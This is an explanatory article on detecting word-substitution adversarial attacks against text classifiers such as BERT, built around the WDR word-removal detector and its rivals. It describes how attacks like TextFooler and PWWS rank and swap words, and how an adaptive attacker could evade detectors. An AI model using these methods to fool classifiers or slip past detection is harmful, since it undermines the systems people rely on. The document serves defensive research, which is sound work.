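# Detecting adversarial inputs by large swings in a model's score

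## How small edits change a classifier's answer

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) dates the first such attack on deep image classifiers to 2013 and reviews the same weakness in models for graphs and text. The change to an image can be too faint to see, and the change to a text is a handful of words, sometimes one. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) changed "funny" to "laughable" in a film review that a neural network had labelled positive with 96.72% confidence. The network then labelled it negative with 74.78% confidence, although the review still ended by recommending the film.

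Attackers often find a word to edit by changing each word in turn and measuring how far the model's score moves. A defender can make the same measurement on every incoming text and treat a large change, called a score swing, as a warning. How useful that warning is depends on how attackers choose their edits.

### Logits, margins and the decision boundary

The target classifier is the model that the attacker wants to fool and the defender wants to protect. For each class, it computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit among the other classes.

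With two classes, the margin alone fixes the confidence. Write z₁ for the logit of the predicted class, z₂ for the other and m for the margin z₁ − z₂. Then

confidence = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−m).

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives a classifier's logits for a scathing film review as 3.44 for "negative" and −3.46 for "positive". The margin is 6.90, which gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−6.90), or 99.9%. An attack then changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly". The logits became −1.85 and 2.17, so the classifier labelled the review positive, with a margin of 4.02 and a confidence of 98.2%.

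At a margin of zero, the two classes have a probability of 50% each. The inputs at which the two leading classes tie make up the decision boundary, and an edit that carries a text across it flips the label. The formula gives a curve that is steep near the boundary and almost flat far from it. A fall in margin from 7 to 4 lowers confidence by less than two percentage points, while an equal fall from 2 to −1 takes the probability of the original class from 88% to 27%. A defender who watches only probabilities can therefore miss a large movement far from the boundary that is plain in the logits.

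With more than two classes, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + e^−m), because the remaining classes also have some of the probability. In a four-class problem, the top class can have a probability just above 25%.

### How an attack picks its words

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters and gradients, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. For images, gradients directly show which small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. These methods do not carry over directly to text, because words do not vary continuously and a slightly shifted word vector usually corresponds to no word. Many text attacks therefore submit variants of a text and compare the scores the model returns.

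TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, follows the usual procedure. It starts with a text that the target classifier labels correctly, deletes one word, submits the rest and records the drop in the correct label's score as that word's importance. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. (With two classes and probabilities as scores, the rise equals the drop, so a flip doubles the word's importance.) After doing this for every word, it sorts the words by importance and discards words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

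Then it tries replacements, starting at the top of the list. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and uses a separate sentence-similarity model to drop any that change the sentence's meaning too much. It submits the text to the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the label, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word.

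Jin and colleagues ran this attack on BERT, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words and then trained further as a classifier. Its accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. On average, the attack changed 6.1% of the words in a review and queried the model 1,134 times. The accuracy of an older convolutional network fell from 89.2% to zero with 3.5% of the words changed, which is seven or eight words in a review of average length. Across five classification datasets and three kinds of model, the share of words changed ranged from 3.5% to 22%.

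Other attacks keep the outline and vary the parts:

- PWWS, from Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the words by combining two numbers, the drop when an "unknown" token replaces the word and the drop that its most damaging synonym achieves.
- BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) describe in *BAE*, ranks words by deletion as TextFooler does, but then masks the word, or inserts a mask beside it, and lets BERT fill the gap.
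- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ranks words by the fall in the logit when a mask replaces them and then takes BERT's suggestions with the original word left in place, which keeps the substitutes closer to its meaning.
- DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the important words, so that a classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats them as unknown.

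Which ranking an attack uses seems to matter less than whether it uses one. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) benchmarked these procedures and found that ranking by deletion and ranking by an unknown token performed about equally well, while the PWWS ranking succeeded more often but needed far more queries. These older attacks are still in use, and the experiments in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) rely on PWWS.

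### The defender's hypothesis

Each of these rankings depends on how far the score moves when a word is removed, which can be measured without secret knowledge. In the word-removal test, a defender who does not know whether a text has been tampered with removes or masks one word at a time and records the score each time. Mosca and colleagues expect this to help reveal tampering because attacks of this kind change as few words as they can. Each changed word should therefore contribute much to the wrong answer, and removing it should restore the text's old label. Their measure, the Word-level Differential Reaction, applies this idea to the margin.

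That is a hypothesis, and it assumes that a few edits cause most of the change in the score and that the search stops as soon as the label flips, leaving the text just across the decision boundary. An invented example shows why both assumptions are necessary. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 4 and the effects of edits add up. Two edits that each lower the margin by 2.5 bring it to −1, and undoing either one raises it to +1.5, which restores the original label. Ten edits worth 0.5 each also bring the margin to −1, but undoing one raises it only to −0.5, so the label stays wrong. The label also stays wrong if the attacker makes two more 2.5-point edits than necessary, because the margin is then −6 and undoing one edit raises it only to −3.5.

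The premise that a few edits decide the classifier's answer has good support on long reviews. Jin and colleagues repeated their attack on BERT, changing the same share of words but picking them at random. On AG's News, a set of short news items in four classes, accuracy was 80.8% under the random attack and 12.5% under the ranked one. On short film reviews, it was 68.3% and 11.5%. The prediction therefore depends on a minority of the words. But the premise is weaker on other material. On a ten-topic set of questions and answers from Yahoo, Ren and colleagues' attack on one network replaced 35.1% of the words on average, or close to forty words in a text of average length. Undoing one of forty edits seems unlikely to restore the original label.

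Removing an edited word does not always restore the original text. Without "laughable", the film review reads "this movie was as hell", which is not what the reviewer wrote. Whether the old label returns depends on how much the rest of the text supports it. When BAE inserts a word, removing that word undoes the edit exactly. When DeepWordBug misspells a word and the classifier already treats the result as unknown, replacing it with the unknown token leaves the score unchanged. A spelling checker is a simpler remedy in that case, and Mosca and colleagues note that spelling checkers work well against such attacks.

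TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack are all designed to stop searching as soon as the label flips. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ADDMU* that most adversarial inputs from these searches therefore lie near the decision boundary, and that a detector may be picking up this nearness rather than the tampering. DeepWordBug's published algorithm instead keeps changing words until it reaches a fixed limit on character edits, even if the label has already flipped. An attacker can also continue the search until the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence, which produces what Yin and colleagues call a far-boundary example.

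Even a search that stops as soon as the label flips can land well beyond the boundary, because stopping there doesn't limit how much the last edit changes the score. In two of Ren and colleagues' examples from AG's News, changing one word flipped the label. Changing "publishing" to "publication" moved an item from Business to Sci/Tech with a confidence of 33.81%. The classifier was close to a tie, since the strongest of the other three classes must have had at least 22%. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" moved another item from Sci/Tech to World with a confidence of 86.66%.

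A model's score can also swing sharply on inputs that aren't adversarial. The labels of some honest texts depend on a single word, and Jin and colleagues' ranking has a separate formula for cases where deleting one word from an unaltered text flips its label. A defender who flagged every flip would block some of these texts too.

### Detection rate, false alarms and the two kinds of attacker

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the inputs whose score passes a threshold. Its detection rate, or recall, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can only raise these two rates or leave them as they are, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. Yin and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold so that at most 10% of ordinary inputs raise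 an alarm and report the detection rate at that point. (They call it the true positive rate. Their one-line gloss on the term in fact describes precision, but the F1 scores that they print fit the usual meaning.)

AUROC lets us compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. If two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two ordinary inputs score 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial input has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one adversarial and one ordinary input, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

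F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a test set holds 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 ordinary inputs, and a detector flags 900 of the adversarial inputs and 100 of the ordinary ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. F1 depends on the proportion of adversarial inputs in the test set, and Mosca and colleagues and Yin and colleagues all test on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary inputs. On such a set, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 near 0.67 does not by itself show that a detector works.

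All these measures also depend on who is attacking. TextFooler and the other attacks above search for a text that fools the target classifier, without checking whether a detector would flag it. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and searches for a text that both flips the label and stays below the alarm threshold. This distinction is separate from the one between white-box and black-box access, since an attacker may know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. An adaptive attacker who can query the classifier can also run the word-removal test, which takes one query per word for each text he checks. For an IMDB review of average length, that is about 215 queries, less than a fifth of the number TextFooler used on an average review when it attacked BERT.

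## Removing one word at a time and watching the score

Mosca and colleagues built a detector from the word-removal test, called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). It removes each word from a text in turn and records the target classifier's margin without that word. A second, much smaller classifier then uses only the list of margins to predict whether the text is adversarial.

### The formula and a film review

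Let y* be the class that the target classifier f predicts for the whole text x. To test the word xᵢ, the defender replaces it with the "unknown" token, runs f again and computes

WDR(xᵢ, f) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max_{y≠y*} f(x∖xᵢ)_y,

where x∖xᵢ is the text after the replacement and f(·)_y is the logit of class y. The value is the margin of the class that f predicted for the whole text, and y* stays the same even if the prediction changes. A negative value therefore means that, without xᵢ, some other class beats y*. With two classes, a negative value on an adversarial text means that the old label has come back. With four classes, the winner could be a third class that was never the right answer.

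Despite its name, WDR measures the margin after a word is removed, without subtracting the margin of the full text. A word with no influence therefore gets the full margin as its value, which might be 7 for a confidently classified text and 0.3 for one near the decision boundary. The list of values thus reflects both how far single words move the score and how close the text already was to the boundary. Yin and colleagues suspect that detectors pick up nearness to the boundary rather than tampering, and this concern applies fairly strongly to WDR.

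The film review from the previous section, in which an attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", shows the measure at work. The table gives the margin of the predicted class after each replacement, with the confidence that follows from it in brackets. (Mosca and colleagues print 6.89 for the first margin, although their rounded logits give 6.90.)

| Word replaced | Original review, predicted "negative" | Edited review, predicted "positive" |
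|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 (99.9%) | 4.02 (98.2%) |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 (96.9%) | −3.64 (2.6%) |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 (99.9%) | −2.75 (6.0%) |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 (99.9%) | 0.79 (68.8%) |
| "realized" | 6.89 (99.9%) | 2.43 (91.9%) |

Removing "worst" from the original review halves the margin, but the label stays the same and the confidence hardly changes. Removing "tough" from the edited review lowers the margin by 7.66, and the classifier labels the review negative again.

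The row for "absolutely" is perhaps more interesting, because it shows that the edited review's score is also sensitive to removing a word the attacker did not change. Removing "absolutely" moves the original review's margin by 0.03 and the edited review's by 3.23, almost as much as removing "worst" moves the original's.

The two edits also depend on each other. Once the first edited position is blank, the two versions differ only in "sick" and "silly", assuming the rest of the review is identical. The original then leans negative by 3.43 and the edited version by 3.64, so "silly" doesn't help the attacker without "tough". With "tough" in place, removing "silly" moves the margin by 6.77. The effects of these edits don't simply add up, as they were assumed to in the previous section's invented example. This helps the defender, because undoing either edit is enough to undo the attack.

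### Training the detector

Mosca and colleagues began with IMDb film reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify them. They used PWWS, the synonym attack of Ren and colleagues, to make one adversarial text from each review. The training set contained 1,500 ordinary and 1,500 adversarial texts. For each text, they computed the WDR value of every word, sorted the values, and padded the list with zeros to make all lists the same length.

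The paper says that the values are sorted by magnitude and calls the first one the largest, which probably means the largest effect, with the lowest margin first. If the highest margin came first, the first value would be negative only when every single removal changed the label, yet the paper reports that negative values in the first positions point to an attack. On that reading, the values shown for the edited review become −3.64, −2.75, 0.79, 2.43, and those for the original become 3.43, 6.76, 6.86, 6.89. The first value then always comes from the removal that lowers the margin most, wherever the word stood in the review.

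Sorting seems to help most on long texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on a related detector, which masks each word, lets a language model fill the gap and computes the same kind of margin. They trained a small neural network on these margins, first in their original order and then sorted. On IMDb reviews, with BERT as the target and PWWS as the attack, sorting raised F1 from 0.866 to 0.946. On AG's News, with a convolutional network as the target, it lowered F1 from 0.969 to 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general improvement to extra information from sorting. But sorting can only remove information, so a likelier reason is that a sorted list is easier to learn from.

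Sorting removes the position of each swing, so the detector cannot distinguish two influential words that stood side by side from two that were a hundred words apart. It also discards the words themselves, so the detector cannot separate "worst", a natural word for a hostile reviewer to use, from "the tough trash", which is odd English. A defender who keeps the unsorted values can still show a human moderator which words moved the score.

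The zeros used as padding could in principle mislead the detector, because a zero is also the margin of a tie. This matters less with PWWS, which replaces words one for one. An original and its adversarial version are therefore about the same length, so the number of zeros doesn't show which one is adversarial.

For the detector, Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the first value in the list is below some threshold, and training builds each new tree to correct the errors of the sum so far. They used 29 trees, each at most three levels deep. The six kinds of classifier they compared on 1,360 test texts performed similarly, with F1 ranging from 90.4% for a simple neural network to 92.4% for XGBoost. The detector's performance therefore probably depends more on the information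 in the margins than on the choice of classifier.

### Results on attacks and texts outside the training set

The F1 that Mosca and colleagues report is an average over the two classes, unlike the F1 for adversarial inputs defined in the previous section. Their figures confirm this. In one test, the detector flagged 95.2% of the adversarial texts and 10.5% of the ordinary ones. Those rates give an F1 of 92.6% for the adversarial class and 92.1% for the ordinary class, and the paper reports 92.4%. A detector that flags everything scores only 33% on this averaged measure.

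The table shows how the detector trained on IMDb reviews performed without retraining. The target model is DistilBERT in every case. IGA is a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates a text and keeps the variants that come closest to changing the label.

| Texts and attack | F1 | Detection rate | F1 of the word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS (the training setting) | 92.1% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
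| IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 86.0% |
| IMDb, IGA | 88.5% | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 65.6% |
| AG's News, PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% | 89.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% | 78.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, IGA | 70.4% | 90.2% | 68.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 29.4% |

On long texts, the detector works well on attacks and datasets it wasn't trained on. It catches TextFooler more reliably than the attack it was trained on, and it performs as well on four-class news as on the two-class reviews used for training. It can handle both because WDR gives one number per word regardless of the number of classes. However, all four attacks replace words and use the classifier's output to guide the search, so these results are only weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a different kind of attack.

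The detector is clearly weakest on the short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. A second detector, trained on AG's News, did only slightly better on them, with an F1 of 71.0% to 75.8%. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain a few words that decide the label, "just like adversarial replacements". The detector still catches most attacks on these reviews, but it also raises many false alarms. If the F1 figures in the table are averages too, an F1 of 68.5% with a detection rate of 82.2% implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 44% of the ordinary reviews. The same calculation for BAE on IMDb gives a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

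Lowering the alarm threshold brings a similar trade-off even in the training setting. By default, the detector flags a text when its estimated probability of an attack is above 0.5, which gave the detection rate of 95.2% and false-alarm rate of 10.5%. A threshold of 0.15 raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false-alarm rate to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues recommend the lower threshold for applications where a missed attack would be disastrous and false alarms do little harm.

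They count 22 of 28 test settings in which WDR beat the baseline and 5 in which it did worse, though their printed averages give 23 and 5. The baseline swaps rare words for common synonyms and watches the score. All five losses were on PWWS attacks. WDR's mean lead was 8.96 percentage points, but this may be overstated because the baseline's F1 seems to cover only the adversarial class. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews attacked with BAE, an F1 of 29.4% averaged over both classes would mean that the baseline flagged more than half of the ordinary reviews, while its result against PWWS on the same dataset would imply about one in ten. If 29.4% is the F1 for the adversarial class alone, the average would be about 48%, and WDR would still lead by roughly half the printed margin.

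### Which values the detector relies on

To find out what the detector had learned, Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a model's output. The first three values in the sorted list had the most influence, and negative values in those positions pushed the verdict towards "adversarial". Beyond the third position, influence no longer followed the order of the list. Mosca and colleagues suggest that two or three replacements are enough to change the label of most texts, so only a few values are informative.

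That explanation does not fit long reviews well. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT, it changed about 13 words in an IMDb review of average length. Yet among the attacks on IMDb reviews, WDR detects TextFooler best. A better explanation is that TextFooler stops searching as soon as the label flips, so the text may lie just across the decision boundary. Undoing any one of the 13 edits, or removing an unaltered word, may then move it back. Zhang and colleagues also attribute their own detector's success against TextFooler to the attack's careful substitutions, which they say keep the text close to the boundary.

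SHAP ranks positions in a sorted list, so it cannot show whether the lowest margins belong to the words the attacker changed. If the list starts with the lowest margin, the result means only that the lowest margins affect the verdict most. Checking whether they belong to the changed words would require comparing the lowest-scoring words with the attacker's edits across many texts. In the film review, the two planted words do score lowest among the words shown, but that is a single case.

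### Later tests of WDR

Other researchers have rerun WDR at least three times since 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared their own detector with it, as did Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *RTD-Guard*. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, used it as a target for an attack that provokes false alarms. The only attack Rusert tested it on for detection was PWWS, and he reports accuracy. Guessing would be 50% accurate on his balanced test sets. The ranges below cover all the target classifiers and attacks in each study.

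| Texts (average length) | Zhang and colleagues, F1 | Rusert, accuracy | Zhu and colleagues, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (43 words) | 88.5–97.1% | 92.3–94.0% | 91.1–94.1% |
| IMDb (215 words) | 80.7–95.0% | 80.3–88.2% | 91.4–95.9% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews (median 152 words) | not tested | not tested | 92.7–96.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (21 words) | not tested | 55.5–77.1% | not tested |
| SST-2, short film reviews (20 words) | 69.8–80.7% | 64.0–80.8% | not tested |

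The original result holds up on news items, and the evidence is fairly strong because two of the three studies came from researchers promoting a rival detector. Zhu and colleagues also report an AUROC between 0.953 and 0.975 across their twelve combinations of dataset and attack. On IMDb reviews attacked with a TextFooler variant that uses stricter grammar checks, WDR had the highest F1 of the seven detectors they compared, including their own. Some of Zhang and colleagues' figures may predate 2025, since an earlier version of their work, *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), already compared WDR with their method on AG's News and IMDb.

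Rusert's figures also confirm the weakness on short texts and help to explain it. Mosca and colleagues applied detectors trained on long reviews or news to Rotten Tomatoes, so the change of dataset might have caused the drop in performance. Rusert trained a separate detector for each dataset, and accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was still only 55.5% when the target was ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. These detectors raised false alarms on 23% to 45% of the unaltered short reviews in the two datasets, compared with 11% to 15% of the unaltered news items. The problem persists after retraining, which suggests that the margins of short unaltered texts resemble those of attacked ones.

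The results for IMDb are harder to reconcile. With DistilBERT as the target and PWWS as the attack, Mosca and colleagues' detector was correct about 92% of the time in their threshold test. Rusert measured 80.3% for the same combination and does not explain the gap. Part of the wider spread seems to come from the target classifier. Zhang and colleagues found an F1 on IMDb of 90.9% to 95.0% with BERT as the target, but 80.7% to 89.3% with ALBERT. Mosca and colleagues had seen such drops only on older, simpler networks and reported none on more complex ones such as BERT. ALBERT is in the same family as BERT, so that pattern is less general than it looked.

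Rusert's comparison with the word-frequency baseline is also much less favourable to WDR, which was more accurate in only 4 of 14 settings, three of them on AG's News. The choice of attack explains part of this, because PWWS accounted for all of WDR's losses in the original study. However, for PWWS attacks on DistilBERT with IMDb reviews, Mosca and colleagues found WDR ahead of the baseline, while Rusert found it slightly behind.

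Mosca and colleagues designed WDR for attacks that replace whole words, but thought the idea might apply "to some extent" to typos. Zhang and colleagues later tested it on misspellings. Against DeepWordBug, which alters letters, WDR reached an F1 of 89.7% to 91.2% on AG's News. This is a little surprising, because a misspelled word that the classifier already treats as unknown produces no swing in this test. The signal would then have to come from the rest of the text, which again suggests that adversarial inputs lie near the boundary.

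### What the method costs and leaves out

WDR runs the target classifier once for every word in a text. Zhu and colleagues timed it on 2,444 news items attacked with TextFooler. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds and WDR took 384.1 seconds, or 43 times as long, which matches the average of 43 words per item in AG's News. If the same pattern held for an IMDb review of average length, WDR would take about 215 times as long as the classifier, although a computer can process many variants of one text at the same time. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and say that it caused no difficulty in their experiments. It could well rule out WDR for a service that must check every incoming text before it answers.

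Zhu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to detectors that imitate the attacker's word ranking. The attacker measures how much each word supports the correct label, while the defender sees only the wrong label that the attack produced and has to measure support for that. They argue that this difference severely degrades such detectors. It is hard to see why it would with two classes, because the margin of one class is the negative of the other's. The objection is stronger with more classes, since the defender does not know which of the remaining labels was correct. But in their own tests on the four classes of AG's News, WDR still reached an F1 of at least 91.1%, so the damage seems small in practice.

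The detector also needs adversarial texts to learn from. A defender can produce them by attacking their own classifier, as Mosca and colleagues did, and training on PWWS alone was enough to catch three other substitution attacks. But this training doesn't prepare the detector for an attack whose margins differ from those in the training set. For example, if the training attack stops as soon as the predicted label flips, the detector learns what texts look like at that point.

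Mosca and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attacker and made such tests a priority for future work. They also expected that defences like theirs could lead to new attacks in which no small group of words has a large effect on the logits.

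## Other ways to measure sensitivity to single words

WDR disturbs a text by blanking one word and then records the classifier's margin. Other detectors change one or both of these choices.

Another way to measure sensitivity to a word is to replace it with a synonym. This keeps the sentence mostly readable, unlike deleting or masking the word, and may restore the word that the attacker removed. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (FGWS), swap rare words for common ones. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, swap many words at random. Sensitivity can also be measured without changing the text, by using gradients. The classifier represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the score would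 change if that vector moved slightly. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines four gradient-based measures.

The builder must also decide what to record. The classifier's probability is easy to obtain but hardly changes when the classifier is very confident. A vote among altered copies of the text gives a label. Importance scores show how influence is distributed over the words, and *TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) flags texts by the spread of these scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity* (GPS; Tuck and Verma, 2026) records how far the model's internal representation of the text moves.

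*SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) compares the predictions of different classifiers without changing the text. In its example, the PWWS attack changed two words in a negative film review, and a convolutional network's probability for "positive" rose from 13% to 68%. Four other classifiers still gave "negative" a probability of at least 67%. But an unaltered review that the network had misclassified produced a similar gap, so this kind of disagreement suggests an error by the target classifier, whether or not anyone has tampered with the text.

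The table compares the methods for a text of n words.

| Method | What it does | Access to the target classifier | Cost per text | Attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | blanks each word, records the margin | logits | about n runs | needed for training |
| FGWS | swaps rare words, records the drop in probability | probabilities, word counts from the training data | 2 runs | used for tuning |
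| Randomized Substitution and Vote | swaps random words in 25 copies, adds up the logits | logits, word counts from the training data | 26 runs | not needed for training |
| SEPP | compares the target with other classifiers | probabilities | 1 run of each classifier | needed for training |
| TextShield | computes four importance scores per word | parameters and gradients | 2 to 3 times as long as one run | needed for training |
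| GPS | masks the top K words, records the shift in representation | gradients and final layer | K + 1 runs and a gradient | needed for training |

### Swapping rare words for common ones

Both Mosca and colleagues and Rusert compared WDR with FGWS, a baseline that uses word frequency. FGWS works because attackers' synonyms tend to be rare. Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with PWWS on IMDb reviews and looked up how often each word occurs in the training data. The words PWWS removed had a mean log frequency of 6.9 (about 990 occurrences), and the words it inserted had a mean of 4.4 (about 80). The gap was wider, 7.6 against 3.4, when they replaced random words with random synonyms. The rarity therefore seems to come from using synonyms at all, rather than from searching for damaging ones. Writers usually choose the common word, so most of its synonyms are rarer.

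The detector considers every word whose frequency is below a threshold. It collects synonyms from WordNet and near neighbours from a table of word vectors, picks the most frequent candidate, and makes the swap if that candidate is more common than the word in the text. It makes all the swaps at once, which turns the text X into X′. If y is the class predicted for X, the detector raises an alarm when

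f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where f(·)_y is the probability of class y and γ is the alarm threshold. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that at most 10% of ordinary validation texts raised an alarm.

In one example, RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then labelled the text negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to change both words back to the originals, which reduced the probability of "negative" to about 0.1%, a drop far above any sensible threshold.

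Making every swap at once can restore the correct label when swapping a single word can't. In the invented example with ten small edits, undoing one edit left the label wrong, but undoing three would restore it. However, a single combined drop doesn't show which word caused it.

FGWS caught 76.4% of the adversarial IMDb reviews produced by PWWS, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. On the short reviews of SST-2, it caught 65.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. Its highest F1, 91.4%, was on IMDb reviews under a simpler attack that picks words at random and replaces each with its most damaging synonym. Mozes and colleagues had used that attack to tune the frequency threshold, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated. When they limited false alarms to about 1% or 5%, the detection rate ranged from 33.6% to 90.0% on IMDb and from 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit.

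An attacker could try to evade FGWS by avoiding rare words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that restricting the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words made them much weaker, because fewer candidates were available. How well FGWS detects the attacks that still succeed is an open question.

### Voting over random rewrites

Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker's edits depend on each other, as "tough" and "silly" did in the film review, and that random changes should break this dependence. They used TextFooler to attack a convolutional network on 1,000 news items, then replaced random words with the "unknown" token. With 40% of the words replaced, the network still classified more than 90% of the ordinary items correctly, along with about half of the adversarial items. Using random synonyms instead corrected more of the adversarial items and kept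 accuracy on ordinary items high.

The detector Randomized Substitution and Vote makes 25 copies of the incoming text. In each copy, it replaces 60% of the words with random synonyms (80% for IMDb reviews), leaving the most frequent words alone. It runs the classifier on every copy, adds up the logits for each class, and takes the class with the highest total as the voted label. If this label differs from the one predicted for the original text, the detector flags the text as adversarial and returns the voted label as its correction.

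Adding logits can give a different result from counting votes, because one copy far from the decision boundary can outweigh several close to it. Suppose the predicted class has margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −3 on three copies. A majority vote would keep the label, but the margins add up to −2, so the detector would raise an alarm.

The rewrites can be very bad English. In one news item, "puts" became "blue", so the text described a security flaw that "blue users at risk". The classifier had labelled the attacked item World with 54.2% confidence, and the vote moved it back to Sci/Tech with 93.6%.

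Averaged over five attacks on BERT, the detector's F1 was 96.5% on IMDb, 92.1% on AG's News and 93.0% on the Yahoo questions, compared with 91.8%, 87.1% and 88.8% for FGWS. The vote also raised accuracy on the attacked IMDb reviews from 14.6% to 88.7%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 92%. With RoBERTa on the Yahoo questions, accuracy on ordinary texts rose from 74.7% to 76.0%, so some false alarms must have led to a wrong label being corrected.

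Performance levelled off at about ten copies in a test on AG's News, so a defender could skip more than half of the runs. The rule has no alarm threshold, but a defender could reduce false alarms by requiring the voted label to win by a minimum margin, though the rule would then miss some attacks.

### Importance from gradients

TextShield measures each word's importance for the predicted class in four ways:

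- The vanilla gradient is the rate of change of the class's probability as the word's vector moves, averaged over the entries of the vector.
- Guided backpropagation computes a similar quantity but keeps only positive contributions, those that support the prediction.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the layers, relative to a neutral input.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from an all-zero vector to the word's actual vector.

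For a word with vector w, the last measure is

(w − w₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_y(w₀ + α(w − w₀))/∂w dα,

where F_y is the probability of the predicted class, w₀ is the all-zero vector and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path.

A detector that uses vanilla gradients also measures how close a text is to the decision boundary. With two classes and a confidence p, the derivative of p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If a word affects the margin equally in a text at the boundary and a text at a margin of 4, its gradient is about 14 times as large in the text at the boundary.

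For each measure, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence in order) processes the list of scores. A small network then combines the four results into a verdict. Shen and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 successful adversarial texts per class and an equal number of ordinary ones. In their main experiments, they left the attack being tested out of the training set, which makes the results more convincing.

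With BERT as the target, F1 ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% over three datasets and four attacks. It exceeded WDR's F1 in all twelve settings, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But Shen and colleagues took the figures for WDR and FGWS from the earlier papers, so the detectors were not tested on the same texts, and a lead of this size is weak evidence of a better detector. F1 was lower on attacks that rewrite whole sentences, between 76.9% and 81.4%.

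TextShield also tries to repair the texts it flags. Its corrector marks a word as suspect if its vanilla-gradient importance R satisfies

R > β(R_max − R_min) + R_min,

and replaces each suspect with its most frequent synonym. If importance runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and β is 0.4, every word above 0.42 is suspect. A β of 0.4 worked best. (The paper's appendix describes β = 0 as marking only the most important word and β = 1 as marking every word, but the formula gives nearly the opposite.)

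On IMDb reviews attacked with TextFooler, detection and correction together raised BERT's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%. On AG's News, accuracy under the same attack rose from 45.5% to 89.5%, and accuracy on ordinary items fell by only 0.6 points. The corrector assumes that the most important words are the ones the attacker changed. If the most important word is one the attacker left alone, the corrector may replace it and leave the attacker's edit in place.

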